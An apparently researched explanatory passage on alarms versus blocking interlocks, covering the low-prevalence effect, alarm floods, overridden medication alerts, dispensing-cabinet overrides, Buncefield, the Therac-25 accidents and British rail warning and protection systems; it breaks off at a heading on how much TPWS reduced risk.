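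This explanation applies best to fast, repetitive work. Participants took less than three seconds per picture, and baggage screeners take three to five. Radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and Fleck and Mitroff cite a 2003 study by Gur and colleagues that found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. But later research found the effect in professionals. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) reports that trained screeners also miss rare targets, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings for radiologists and drivers. One of the research groups made an informed guess in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that rarity may account for about half the cancers missed in breast screening.

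The effect may be even stronger at the very low rates common in real screening. Players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who is good at finding common kinds of fraud could therefore often miss a rare kind in the same queue.

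*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the largest synthesis so far, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separated sensitivity, or how well people can tell a target from other items, from the criterion, or how much evidence they need before they report a target. When targets were rare, sensitivity did not change significantly, but the criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift. Better training in what a target looks like would therefore not remove the cause of missed rare targets.

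Caruso and colleagues also give reasons to expect a smaller effect outside the laboratory. Experimenters often tell participants after each picture whether they were right, and the shift was larger in those studies. Few reviewers get such prompt feedback. The shift was also larger in smaller studies, a possible sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the eligible results had enough data to include.

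Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect in some tasks. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted ambiguous items into categories. As one category became rarer, people began to include items in it that they had earlier left out. A reviewer who judges whether claims look "suspicious" but never learns which were fraudulent might likewise become harsher as fraud declines.

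The detector helps the reviewer somewhat by concentrating the bad cases. In the payments example, it raises their share from 0.1% of all payments to 4.3% of the reviewer's queue. But that is still a low share. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people who couldn't correct themselves missed 19% of targets when 10% of the pictures contained one, and 31% when 2% did. If the reviewer missed 30% of the flagged frauds, 37% of all the fraud would get through, as in the earlier comparison of alarms and blocks. Reading a claim differs from searching a picture, so these miss rates are only a reason not to assume that a reviewer will catch 90%.

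### Alarm floods

One fault in a plant can disturb dozens of measurements at once, each with its own alarm, and leave the operator with too many alarms to read. Engineers call this an alarm flood. A higher PPV does not prevent a flood, because every alarm in it may be true.

The best-known case is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. An electrical storm disrupted several units that morning. Over the next few hours, liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. The liquid overflowed into the flare system, which burns off waste gas. A pipe there broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries.

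HSE investigated the accident and found that the two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before it, about one every two and a half seconds. There were too many alarms, they were poorly prioritised, and the control screens gave no clear overview of the process, so the operators could not pick out the alarms that mattered.

The accident helped prompt EEMUA 191, an alarm guide first published in 1999 by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, an industry body. For normal running, the guide rates an average of less than one alarm per operator every ten minutes as very likely acceptable, one every five minutes as manageable, one every two minutes as likely too demanding, and more than one a minute as very likely unacceptable. In the first ten minutes after a major upset, fewer than ten alarms should be manageable, and more than 100 is excessive.

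The American standard ISA-18.2 gives similar figures. About 150 alarms a day per operator is very likely acceptable, and about 300 is the most an operator can manage. Its usual benchmark for the start of an alarm flood is more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The operators at Milford Haven received alarms at about 25 times that rate. These benchmarks rest largely on engineering experience, and meeting them does not prove that an operator will respond correctly.

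Alarm floods also undermine the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1. The fault that creates the hazard also sets off the flood, so an operator who answers nine out of ten alarms on ordinary days may answer almost none in an emergency. The average is then a poor guide to the operator's reliability when an accident is about to happen, which is when it matters most.

Hospital staff face a steadier alert overload. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites an academic health system where 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took up about 71 hours of staff time. That averages less than five seconds per alert, which is hardly long enough to read it and check the patient's record.

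A queue of flagged payments or claims can usually wait, unlike an alarm for a rising tank level. But the jump in nasal spray flags at the Shanghai hospital suggests that a rule change can overload reviewers as suddenly as a plant fault can overload operators.

### Overridden medication alerts

Medication alerts provide the largest body of evidence on how professionals respond to software alarms. Poly's 2020 review of 23 studies, summarised in *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts.

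Overriding an alert can be the right decision. If 70% of alerts are false, a perfect doctor would override 70% of them. In the studies that Poly reviewed, assessors judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate, and the share depended heavily on the type of alert.

| Subject of the alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63–100% |
| Dose | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 27–88% |
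| Interaction between drugs | 0–95% |
| Drugs unsuitable for older patients | 14–57% |

Inappropriate overrides were associated with a higher risk of harm from the drug than appropriate ones. The cry-wolf effect therefore puts patients at risk, but the override rate alone is not enough to measure that risk.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 drug allergy alerts from a hospital in Alabama in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Many of the alerts seem to have been unnecessary. Only 9.7% concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, while the rest concerned a related drug. In 70% of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before, and in 52% of cases the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded.

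In the same data, prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening and 98.9% when it was milder, which suggests that they were not weighing each alert carefully. Physicians at the hospital told Masud and colleagues that they often expected a false alert and picked a meaningless reason to dismiss it, so a written reason is weak evidence that anyone thought about the case. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could drop 52% to 70% of the alerts, but they did not test whether that would be safe.

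Hospitals keep such alerts partly because the people who approve them and the people who receive them have different incentives. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* reports interviews with 22 staff at a Boston hospital. Members of the committees that approve alerts feared that without an alert, a clinician would miss something and a regulator would blame the hospital. One described a culture in which "over alerting is better than under alerting". A member of the information systems team considered an alert very good if clinicians accepted it even 20% of the time. The committees were reluctant to add new alerts but seldom changed or retired old ones. The interviews explain how over-alerting can persist, but not how common these attitudes are, because the sample is small and most of the clinicians invited did not reply.

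### Do alerts improve prescribing and patients' health?

An alert can influence a doctor who overrides it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial of an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. The trial's designers called the alert a hard stop, but it was a soft stop, because doctors could dismiss it by giving a reason, without anyone else's approval.

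Doctors overrode the alert 59.6% of the time and postponed it another 14.6%. Yet 49.9% of patients in the alert group received treatment in line with its advice, compared with 34.6% in the group whose doctors saw no alert, and their blood pressure fell significantly more. Many doctors seem to have read the advice, closed the alert and acted later, for example after measuring the blood pressure again. Counting overrides alone would have made a useful alert look like a failure. In four cases, a doctor appeared to have ordered a drug from the alert by mistake.

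Most studies find that alerts improve prescribing. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review of 69 studies, found a benefit in 58 of them. Randomised trials, the more rigorous design, found a benefit less often (8 of 13) than studies that compared prescribing before and after an alert was introduced (50 of 56). Most of the studies failed the review's quality criteria, and only 12 of the 56 before-and-after studies accounted for seasonal changes. Prescribing improved in 9 of 11 studies of alerts based on laboratory results, but in only 5 of 10 studies of drug interaction alerts.

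Only 11 of the 69 studies reported effects on patients' health. Seven found an improvement, such as fewer falls or a shorter hospital stay. Two found no significant effect, one found unintended consequences, and one found a rise in surgical infections.

The review for the US agency similarly found moderate evidence that alerts reduce medication errors and weak evidence that they reduce harm from drugs. The evidence on errors is weaker than that rating suggests. The best meta-analysis in the review, by Ciapponi and colleagues, estimated the odds of a medication error with computerised ordering and alerts at 0.74 times the odds without alerts. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.31 to 1.79, so the data are compatible with either a large reduction or a substantial increase in errors.

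The evidence for improving existing systems is somewhat firmer. Ciapponi and colleagues found that enhanced systems, some of which added barcodes or closer supervision by pharmacists, reduced the odds of harm from drugs by 18% compared with standard ones (95% confidence interval 6% to 29%). Removing bad alerts may be safe. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* describes two studies of hospitals that removed or modified unhelpful allergy alerts for penicillin and related antibiotics. Neither found an increase in severe allergic reactions, but these are rare enough that two studies could easily miss a small increase.

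## How do blocking controls fail?

An interlock works without anyone's attention at the moment of danger, so it avoids most of the problems people have with alarms. But it still depends on the people who write its rule, test it, switch it off for repairs and release the cases it stops. In two of the best-known accidents involving interlocks, one at a British fuel depot and one with a Canadian radiation machine, the protection was already missing when it was needed.

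### Spurious trips

Designing for safety causes some spurious trips, in which an interlock acts when there is no hazard. Kemble explains that a plant's safety system will usually trip the plant if it detects a fault in its own sensor or logic, so a broken sensor can stop a healthy process.

Designers can trade spurious trips against missed hazards by adding sensors and choosing how many must agree. Suppose the sensors fail independently, and each one misses 1% of hazards and gives one false reading in ten years.

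| Arrangement | Chance of missing a hazard | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01 | One in 10 years |
| Two sensors, either can trip the plant | 0.0001 | One in 5 years |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 0.0199 | Almost none |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 0.0003 | Almost none |

The last two rows apply only if technicians repair a sensor with a false reading before another one goes wrong. A third sensor greatly reduces both kinds of error but adds hardware to buy and maintain.

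Screening software does much worse from the start. If the fraud detector in the earlier payments example blocked every payment it flagged, about 96% of the blocked payments would be legitimate.

Frequent stops also lead people to treat every stop as a nuisance. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), stopped often. One therapist reported an average of 40 stops on some days because the dose rate seemed too low, according to *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar in Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). An operator at another clinic testified that she had become insensitive to the machine's malfunctions, most of which did not involve patient safety. Some of the stops may have been justified, since the beam may really have been weak, but operators learned to expect a harmless cause.

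### Dormant failure at Buncefield

A dormant failure is a fault that nobody notices until the hazard arrives. The standard example comes from the explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, on 11 December 2005. *Buncefield* (2011), by HSE and the Environment Agency, explains the causes of the explosion. The two agencies together regulate major-hazard sites in England as the Competent Authority.

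Petrol had been flowing into Tank 912 since the previous evening. An automatic gauge measured the level, displayed it in the control room and controlled three alarms set at different heights. At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck. The display showed a constant level while the tank kept filling, and none of the alarms sounded because all three depended on the gauge. The tank's interlock, an independent high-level switch, also failed to close the valves on the incoming pipelines or sound its own alarm.

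At 5:37 a.m. petrol began to spill from vents in the roof. More than 250,000 litres escaped and formed a vapour cloud that exploded just after 6 a.m. The accident injured more than 40 people but killed nobody. The fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and lasted five days.

The high-level switch relied on a lid that floated on the petrol. When the petrol rose too high, the lid should have lifted a hanging weight, which would have raised a magnet and triggered the shutdown. A check lever let technicians test the circuit without overfilling the tank. The lever had three positions:

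- **Horizontal:** the normal working position.
- **Raised:** the test position, which imitated the arrival of the lid and set off the alarm circuit.
- **Lowered:** a test position for tanks where the same model of switch detected a low level. On Tank 912, which needed only high-level protection, this position disabled the switch.

A padlock should have held the lever horizontal. TAV Engineering, which designed and supplied the switch, did not explain this to the installer, Motherwell Control Systems. Motherwell's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering, and they left it off. After the periodic tests, the lever was either lowered or free to fall.

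The tests could not reveal this fault because raising the lever set off the alarm circuit as it should, and the switch became disabled only afterwards. The disabled switch was then silent, just as a working switch is until the tank is too full. None of the depot's staff knew that the padlock mattered.

The usual formula for the probability of failure on demand (PFD) assumes that a test leaves the protection in working order. At Buncefield, a test could disable the switch if the lever was left down afterward, so testing more often would have created more opportunities for this failure.

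The gauge had shown more signs of trouble, sticking 14 times since the end of August, but supervisors sometimes freed it themselves and did not always log the fault. The Competent Authority points out that the unreliable gauge and the disabled switch each made the depot more dependent on the other. In a second dormant failure, the control screen's red emergency stop button for the tank valves had never worked, and several supervisors did not know this.

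The tank overflowed two and a half hours after the gauge stuck. Operators normally need far less time than that to respond to an alarm, but the supervisors, who relied on alarms to control filling, received none.

### Bypasses left in place

Unlike a dormant failure, a bypass is known to somebody. The danger is that people leave it in place after the test or repair that required it, because production continues as normal and nothing reminds them to restore the protection.

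The Buncefield depot also used tanks without working high-level switches, which had the same effect as a bypass, although nobody had disconnected a working switch. By the first week of April 2004, people at the depot knew that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working. They kept using the tank, and it did not get a new switch until 1 July. Before that, Tank 911, a very busy petrol tank, had operated without a high-level switch for at least nine months.

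Even a short bypass can greatly weaken a good interlock. If the interlock is out of service for a fraction q of the time, and hazards are equally likely throughout, then:

effective PFD = q + (1 − q) × PFD

An interlock with a PFD of 0.01 that is out of service for one week a year has an effective PFD of about 0.029. If it is out of service for three months, about as long as the switch on Tank 912 was, its effective PFD for that year is about 0.26, which is worse than the 0.1 usually assumed for an alarm. The true figure may be higher because people often bypass a control when equipment is already malfunctioning. Train drivers have also isolated protective equipment to keep moving.

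According to Kemble, the international alarm standard requires a site to identify interim alarms or procedures if a safety alarm will be out of service for more than one shift, unless the process is already safe. The same precaution makes sense for an interlock. A bypass in screening software is also easy to forget, because a disabled rule produces no flags, just like a working rule that nobody has broken.

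### Releases that become routine

Many blocks need an emergency release, but people may come to use it every day. Hospitals have this problem with automated dispensing cabinets, which are computerised medicine stores on wards that restrict and track access. A pharmacist normally verifies a prescription before a nurse takes the medicine, but in an emergency the nurse can override the block and take it sooner. If the nurse can do this alone, the cabinet is only a soft stop for that medicine.

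Jung, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, reviewed 54 publications on these cabinets. One of them, by Paterson and colleagues, examined whether overrides in an American emergency department were necessary. For about 27% of the medicines taken by override, the pharmacist had verified the prescription by the time the patient received the drug, so the override saved no time.

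This is a share of overrides, not of all medicines taken from the cabinets, so it does not measure how often nurses override. The other 73% were not necessarily emergencies. Those patients may have received the drug sooner, but some could perhaps have waited. Paterson and colleagues recommend regular retraining so that overriding does not become a habit. The habit forms easily because an override saves effort immediately, while the errors a pharmacist would have caught are less visible.

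Hospitals can also weaken a block by allowing staff to override it for more medicines. In another study in the review, changes to hospital policy increased the number of medicines approved for override from 80 to 106. A longer list may suit real emergencies better, but it leaves more medicines with only a soft stop. Taylor and colleagues described a death related to a dispensing cabinet and recommended that hospitals examine overrides more closely and remove drugs that paralyse the muscles from the cabinets.

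Staff may also bypass a block in ways its designers never intended. *Nurses´ perceptions of automated dispensing cabinets* (2020) surveyed 81 Finnish nurses. In an anaesthesia and surgical unit, 94% agreed that nurses took medicines every day while someone else was logged in, as did 48% in an intensive care unit. Nearly all said they usually recorded the medicines they took, but those records would often name the wrong person. Counting overrides would not detect this, because nobody needs an override when the cabinet is already open.

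### Therac-25 and the missing interlocks

People who trust a block may decide that they no longer need other safeguards. AECL's earlier machine, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. Its computer only made the machine more convenient to use. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software for safety and chose not to duplicate all the hardware interlocks. Leveson and Turner report that this approach was becoming more common, as companies either put more faith in software or decided that hardware interlocks were not worth the expense.

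AECL excluded programming errors from its 1983 safety analysis. It assumed that extensive testing had reduced them, and noted that software does not wear out. Software doesn't wear out, but programming errors are systematic, like a classifier's misses. AECL also put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the number.

In six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses of radiation. Leveson and Turner describe one in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986 in particular detail. The machine could treat patients with either X-rays or electrons. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, changed it to "e" for electrons, and quickly pressed the return key to move through the other fields.

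Her speed exposed a programming error. One part of the program had already set the beam for X-rays and did not detect her correction, while another part set the turntable, which positions equipment in the beam's path, for electrons. The software seems to have had no check for this mismatch.

The screen showed "beam ready" and the operator started the treatment. The machine stopped almost immediately and displayed "Malfunction 54", a message the manual did not explain. It also displayed a dose of only 6 units of radiation out of 202. This reading was wrong because the dose sensors had saturated, so the overdose looked like one of the machine's many underdoses. Later simulations suggested that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180.

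The software treated the malfunction as a low-priority pause, which an operator could clear with a single key up to five times in a row. The operator pressed the key as usual, and the patient felt a second shock as he was trying to get up from the table. He died from the overdose five months later. Three weeks after his accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who also received an overdose and died.

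Trust in the machine's safeguards made these accidents harder to recognise. The operator who had become insensitive to malfunctions also testified that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL modified a switch and claimed this had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, later cited that claim as a reason they had not suspected an overdose there.

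The Therac-20 had the same programming error that was behind the deaths in Tyler, but its independent circuits prevented the beam from turning on, and it injured nobody. At the University of Chicago, the machine's fuses and breakers sometimes tripped three times a week when new students were using it, and then not for months. The trips had seemed like a nuisance ever since the university acquired the machine, until Frank Borger, a physicist there, linked them to unusual ways of editing the data, and then to the programming error. This is close to a natural experiment on the value of an independent interlock, although the two machines differed in other ways. It also shows the risk of dismissing trips as spurious, since these were signs of a potentially fatal error.

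In January 1987, a different programming error caused another overdose in Yakima. According to Leveson and Turner, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not ensure safe operation and called for a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL also added a circuit to stop the beam after a single pulse at an unsafe level. An inspection of the code that controlled beam scanning and energy selection found no errors, but the code was too complex to give much confidence in its reliability. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* therefore concluded that those functions also needed interlocks independent of the computer.

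Leveson and Turner advise designers not to remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. Keeping the interlocks is not enough if they depend on the same computer, and Leveson warns in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective thirty years after the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. In a payment system, the equivalent of removing the interlocks might be to stop auditing unflagged payments because the block seems to catch the fraud.

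### Cases the rule's author did not foresee

A block can also do harm when every part works. The detector accurately registers that the rule's condition is met, but the rule does not suit the case, so a better sensor would not help.

An alert at the Mayo Clinic warned staff if a patient's isolation precautions did not match the patient's infection. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, found that overrides of this alert rose sharply in April 2023. They found no error in its logic and no recent change to the software. But the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19 around that time, so the same rule was operating under different conditions.

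Another alert at the clinic reminded doctors to verify the medicines a patient had been taking at home. It appeared if a doctor started this process before the pharmacist had finished their part. The alert appeared 303,166 times in six months, and staff took no action on 99% of them. A block with the same rule could have delayed many admissions just because staff worked in a different order.

These were alerts, so anyone who saw that the rule did not fit could dismiss them. With an absolute block, such as level 8 in Yuyao, that person would also need authority to override it, and possibly nobody present would have that authority. Finding someone who can change the rule may take time. The Mayo Clinic's panel of more than thirty experts on alerts was unfamiliar with the isolation alert. Until someone changes a bad rule, the block stops every similar case, which can delay urgent care in a hospital.

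But this lack of authority also makes a block effective. The operator in Tyler thought the machine's stop was harmless, and she had the authority to continue. A block that she could not release alone might have spared the patient the second shock.

### The case for blocks

These failures do not show that alarms would have worked better. At Buncefield, the gauge's three alarms failed before the fuel reached the interlock's trigger level. The supervisors who would have had to respond worked 12-hour shifts and sometimes 84 hours in seven days. Fatigue and a long run of false alarms can make people less likely to act on an alarm, but they do not affect an interlock.

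The Competent Authority concluded that overfill protection should be independent of normal monitoring, and that safety systems should not rely on an operator's response to alarms. The Baker report on the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion had reached the same conclusions. *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites*, by the board that investigated Buncefield, similarly called for high-integrity systems to keep fuel inside tanks.

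Accident reports also give a one-sided picture, because a block that works leaves little to investigate. Studies of dispensing cabinets offer some evidence of the benefits of blocking. In the review by Jung and colleagues, errors in selecting and preparing medicines fell from 1.96% to 0.69% after an Australian emergency department introduced the cabinets. Dispensing errors in a Taiwanese intensive care unit fell from 3.87 to 0 per 100,000. These before-and-after comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the block, because the cabinets also change how staff store and find medicines.

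Blocks also act consistently, so engineers can test them and fix a fault in every copy. After Buncefield, TAV added a pin to its switch so that the lever could not drop below horizontal. With the new design, technicians no longer had to know about the padlock to avoid disabling the switch.

A test is useful only if it resembles the conditions in which the control must work and leaves the control working afterward. AECL said it had tested the Therac-25's software for 2,700 hours, but later explained this meant 2,700 hours of use. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault that occurred in Tyler until the hospital's physicist told them to edit the data quickly. Ed Miller, an FDA official quoted by Leveson and Turner, concluded that testing was unlikely to find every error that depends on precise timing, so machines also need protection against the consequences of errors.

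Testing is most convincing for a simple block, such as a circuit that stops the beam when radiation exceeds a set level. It is much less convincing when a trained classifier, such as a fraud detector, controls the block, because its measured miss rate may not hold for new kinds of fraud.

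## What happened where the same hazard had both kinds of control?

Britain's railways and several hospitals have used both an alarm and a block against the same hazard, which allows a more direct comparison than accident reports do. In each case, the block changed people's behaviour more than the alarm did. But blocks also caused harm in exceptional cases, such as when patients urgently needed the drug that the software blocked. Most of these comparisons are uncontrolled, and the investigators stopped the one randomised trial early because of such cases.

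### The Automatic Warning System

A train that runs past a red signal may hit another train. At 125 mph a train needs a mile and a quarter to stop, so drivers see one or more yellow caution signals before a red one. A driver who misses the cautions cannot stop at the red.

In the 1950s the nationalised British Railways began installing the Automatic Warning System (AWS), which sounds a warning in the cab. Bickell explains how it works in the trade magazine *The Rail Engineer*. Two magnets lie between the rails, typically 180 metres before a signal. The first is a permanent magnet that prepares a receiver on the train. The second is an electromagnet that has power only when the signal is green. If the receiver detects the electromagnet, a bell rings and the driver doesn't need to do anything. If it doesn't, a horn sounds and the driver must press and release a button within a few seconds,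 or the brakes come on. Once the driver has done so, a display shows black and yellow spokes as a reminder of the warning.

AWS is therefore an alarm that fails closed, braking the train if the driver does not respond in time. An electromagnet that loses power also sets off the horn, so that fault causes a false alarm rather than a missed warning. The automatic braking protects against a driver who has fallen asleep or collapsed, but not against one who presses the button and carries on at the same speed, because AWS does not check whether the train slows down. According to Bickell, nobody had expected a driver to acknowledge the warnings before a red signal and then drive on.

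But drivers got plenty of practice in pressing the button without braking. The horn sounds at every signal that is not green, and it makes the same sound for an early caution as for a red. On busy commuter lines, where trains follow each other closely, a driver may pass one early caution after another, cancelling the horn each time while driving properly. Permanent magnets before some speed restrictions also set off the horn for every train, including those already going slowly enough.

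Managers of British Railways' Southern Region foresaw this problem. The region developed a version that showed the driver both the signal just passed and the next one ahead, but it cost three times as much as the standard AWS, which the region eventually installed.

Drivers could also cancel the horn and then forget the warning. When a train was due to stop at a station between a caution signal and a red one, the driver acknowledged the caution, then stopped and carried out station duties. When the guard rang the bell to depart, the driver might start without noticing that the signal ahead was still red. Bickell attributes a series of serious accidents from the 1980s onwards to such departures and to drivers who cancelled the horn and drove on.

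On 19 September 1997, a high-speed passenger train passed two caution signals and a red one at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train, killing seven people. Its Automatic Warning System (AWS) was switched off, so it neither sounded a horn nor applied the brakes. Experimental equipment that could have stopped the train was also switched off. The accident shows that bypasses can completely disable both alarms and blocks, but it doesn't show how well drivers respond to a working horn.

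### The Train Protection and Warning System

British Rail, as the company was by then called, first planned to replace the weak link with automatic train protection, which monitors a train's speed continuously and brakes if the driver does not slow down in time. It tested two versions but estimated that fitting the whole network would cost £14 million for each death prevented. In 1994 it dropped the national plan and looked for something cheaper.

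The result was the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which applies the brakes without waiting for a driver to miss a deadline. It uses pairs of radio transmitters between the rails, and at a signal they are live only when the signal is red. There are two arrangements:

- **Train stop:** the two transmitters are together at the signal. A train that receives both at once has passed the red signal, and its brakes come on.
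- **Overspeed sensor:** the two transmitters are some distance apart on the approach to the signal. Equipment on the train times the interval between them and applies the brakes if the train is going too fast to stop safely.

TPWS is meant to stop a train before it reaches a point where it could hit something, but it does not prevent the train from passing a red signal. Railways usually keep about 180 metres of track beyond a signal clear to give trains room to stop.

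*The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (Train Protection Strategy Group, 2015), a draft by a British rail industry committee, describes how TPWS spread. Trials began in 1997. After a collision at Ladbroke Grove killed 31 people in 1999, new regulations sped up installation, and the industry finished in 2003. The original plan covered about 20% of signals, but the industry fitted TPWS to around 13,000, or 42%, including all the main signals that protect junctions. The work cost about £560 million.

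TPWS is still the main protection on the network. According to *Train protection systems*, guidance from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), TPWS is the legal minimum, and operators must install automatic train protection where reasonably practicable. The industry's safety body expects the move to a newer automatic system to take 30 years.

Because the railway kept AWS when it added TPWS, the comparison is between an alarm alone and an alarm backed by a block.

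The block also depends on how hard the train can brake. Designers placed the overspeed sensors for trains that can brake at 12% of gravitational acceleration. On lines faster than 100 mph, with 200 metres of clear track beyond the signal, the standard arrangement protects such a train at speeds up to about 75 mph, but a train that brakes at 9% only up to about 65 mph. The Strategy Group considered redesigning TPWS nationally for these weaker brakes, but found that the benefits would be worth only 0.3 times the cost at new signalling schemes and 0.1 times the cost at existing signals.

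A block can work and still not stop a train soon enough. At Didcot on 22 August 2007, a driver responded wrongly to a caution signal and passed the red one after it. TPWS operated correctly, according to the government's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB, 2008), but the train came to rest on another line at the junction. Nobody was hurt, although two trains could have collided in slightly different circumstances. Slippery rails can also prevent a train from stopping in time, because braking has little effect when the wheels have too little grip.

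### How often TPWS fails

The Strategy Group gives a 2% probability that TPWS fails to operate when needed. This figure comes from the industry's risk model and is not a measured rate. It includes equipment failures, a small allowance for drivers who restart after an automatic stop, and other errors such as wrongly isolating the equipment while the train is in service.

The equipment seems to be much more reliable than that. From January 2002 to April 2013, TPWS should have braked a train that passed a red signal on 1,770 occasions. It did not work as intended on five of them. In one case, a maintenance worker had wrongly removed a fuse. In another, a power failure had left the signal dark, and TPWS does not work at a dark signal. In two more, someone had isolated the equipment on the train because of an earlier fault. Nobody found the cause of the fifth failure.

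The Strategy Group counts only the unexplained case as an undetected equipment failure. That is reasonable for judging the hardware, but a train with isolated equipment is as unprotected as one with a hidden fault. The next table compares the possible measures.

| What the figure covers | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected equipment failures | 1 of 1,770 demands | 0.06% |
| All failures to act, including isolated equipment | 5 of 1,770 demands | 0.28% |
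| The risk model's allowance for equipment and people | An assumption | 2% |
| Drivers who restarted after an automatic stop | 41 of 929 stops | 4.4% |

The last row has a smaller denominator because it includes only trains that TPWS stopped without any action by the driver. Together, the 41 restarts and five failures equal about 2.6% of all 1,770 demands. This figure is rough because the counts cover slightly different periods, but it suggests that the model's 2% is about right and perhaps a little low.

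Measured by probability of failure on demand (PFD), the hardware's record would fall in the SIL 3 band, while the model's estimate for hardware and people together falls in the SIL 1 band. One undetected failure is too little data to establish the hardware's rate firmly, but most of the estimated unreliability comes from what people do around the interlock.

Frequent testing helps explain the hardware's good record. The cab equipment tests itself whenever a driver powers it up, about every four hours on average, so a hidden fault in the control unit seldom lasts long.

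But finding a fault is useful only if somebody responds. In 2014, a passenger train passed two red signals at Greenford, in west London, and TPWS did not brake it at either. The equipment had isolated itself when the driver prepared the train at Paddington. A flashing light in the cab indicated the isolation, but the train still left with no automatic protection. The automatic block had been reduced to an alarm that depended on the driver noticing the light.

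### Reset and continue

The industry calls the restarts in the table "reset and continue". TPWS stops a train that has passed a red signal, but the driver assumes the stop was a fault, resets the equipment and drives on towards the danger without contacting the signaller who controls the line.

The former train driver van der Mark (2016), in *Better safety, not more safety*, describes how this became a habit at his depot. When engineers introduced TPWS, they combined its controls with those of AWS and shortened the time limit for cancelling the horn. Drivers previously had three to four seconds, and could press the button early if they saw a warning coming. The new electronics allowed 2.7 seconds, or only 2 seconds on trains that could exceed 100 mph, and no longer accepted an early press. The depot's managers also told drivers not to reach for the button until the horn started. Reaching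 and pressing took 1.6 to 1.9 seconds, so drivers of fast trains had almost no time to correct a mistake.

As a result, AWS stopped many more trains. The cab display did not show clearly which system had acted, so drivers blamed the new one, TPWS, and thought it was stopping them for no reason. They got used to resetting the equipment or switching it off as faulty, waiting for the brakes to release and driving on. One driver did this after TPWS had correctly stopped him for passing a red signal where two tracks merged into one. An alert signaller reached him by radio and prevented a head-on collision.

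This is one driver's account of one depot, but the national figures support his explanation. TPWS also brakes trains that approach certain speed restrictions too fast. Its simple design suits this task poorly because trains differ in how late they can safely brake, and many of the stops are unnecessary. In 2004 and 2005, trains approaching permanent speed restrictions triggered the brakes about 59 times a month. Between 2005 and 2014, only about six times a month did TPWS stop a train that had passed a red signal and whose driver had not braked. A driver stopped by TPWS was therefore roughly ten times as likely to be approaching a speed restriction as to have passed a red signal.

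The cry-wolf effect can also undermine a block. A driver can't ignore the brakes, but many unnecessary stops can influence what the driver does next. The Strategy Group was concerned about this possible link. Earlier analysis had concluded that unnecessary stops at speed restrictions would need to fall by more than half to affect restarts significantly. By 2012–2014, brake applications at speed restrictions had fallen by 39%, to 36 a month, mainly because drivers had learned where to approach more slowly.

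At the ends of station platforms, the block created a new hazard. TPWS stopped many trains halfway along the platform, so drivers began to creep in at about 3 mph. On trains with doors that passengers opened by hand, commuters got off before the train had stopped. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, later changed the settings at 660 buffer stops so trains could approach at 10 mph. Automatic stops there fell considerably, and most of the safety benefit remained.

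The industry also changed the rules for releasing a stopped train. Drivers had been able to release an automatic stop alone, but after the near collision the rule book required them to report every stop to the signaller and get agreement before releasing it. Van der Mark writes that delays then rose sharply. The rule depends on drivers obeying it, because they can still physically reset the equipment themselves.

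New trains have a clearer display with three separate indicator lights, which deals with the confusion more directly and is intended to reduce restarts. A working group led by the Association of Train Operating Companies found that the lights added little to the cost of a new train but were not reasonably practicable for existing ones, so each company decided for itself what to do about its older trains.

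### How much did TPWS reduce the risk?

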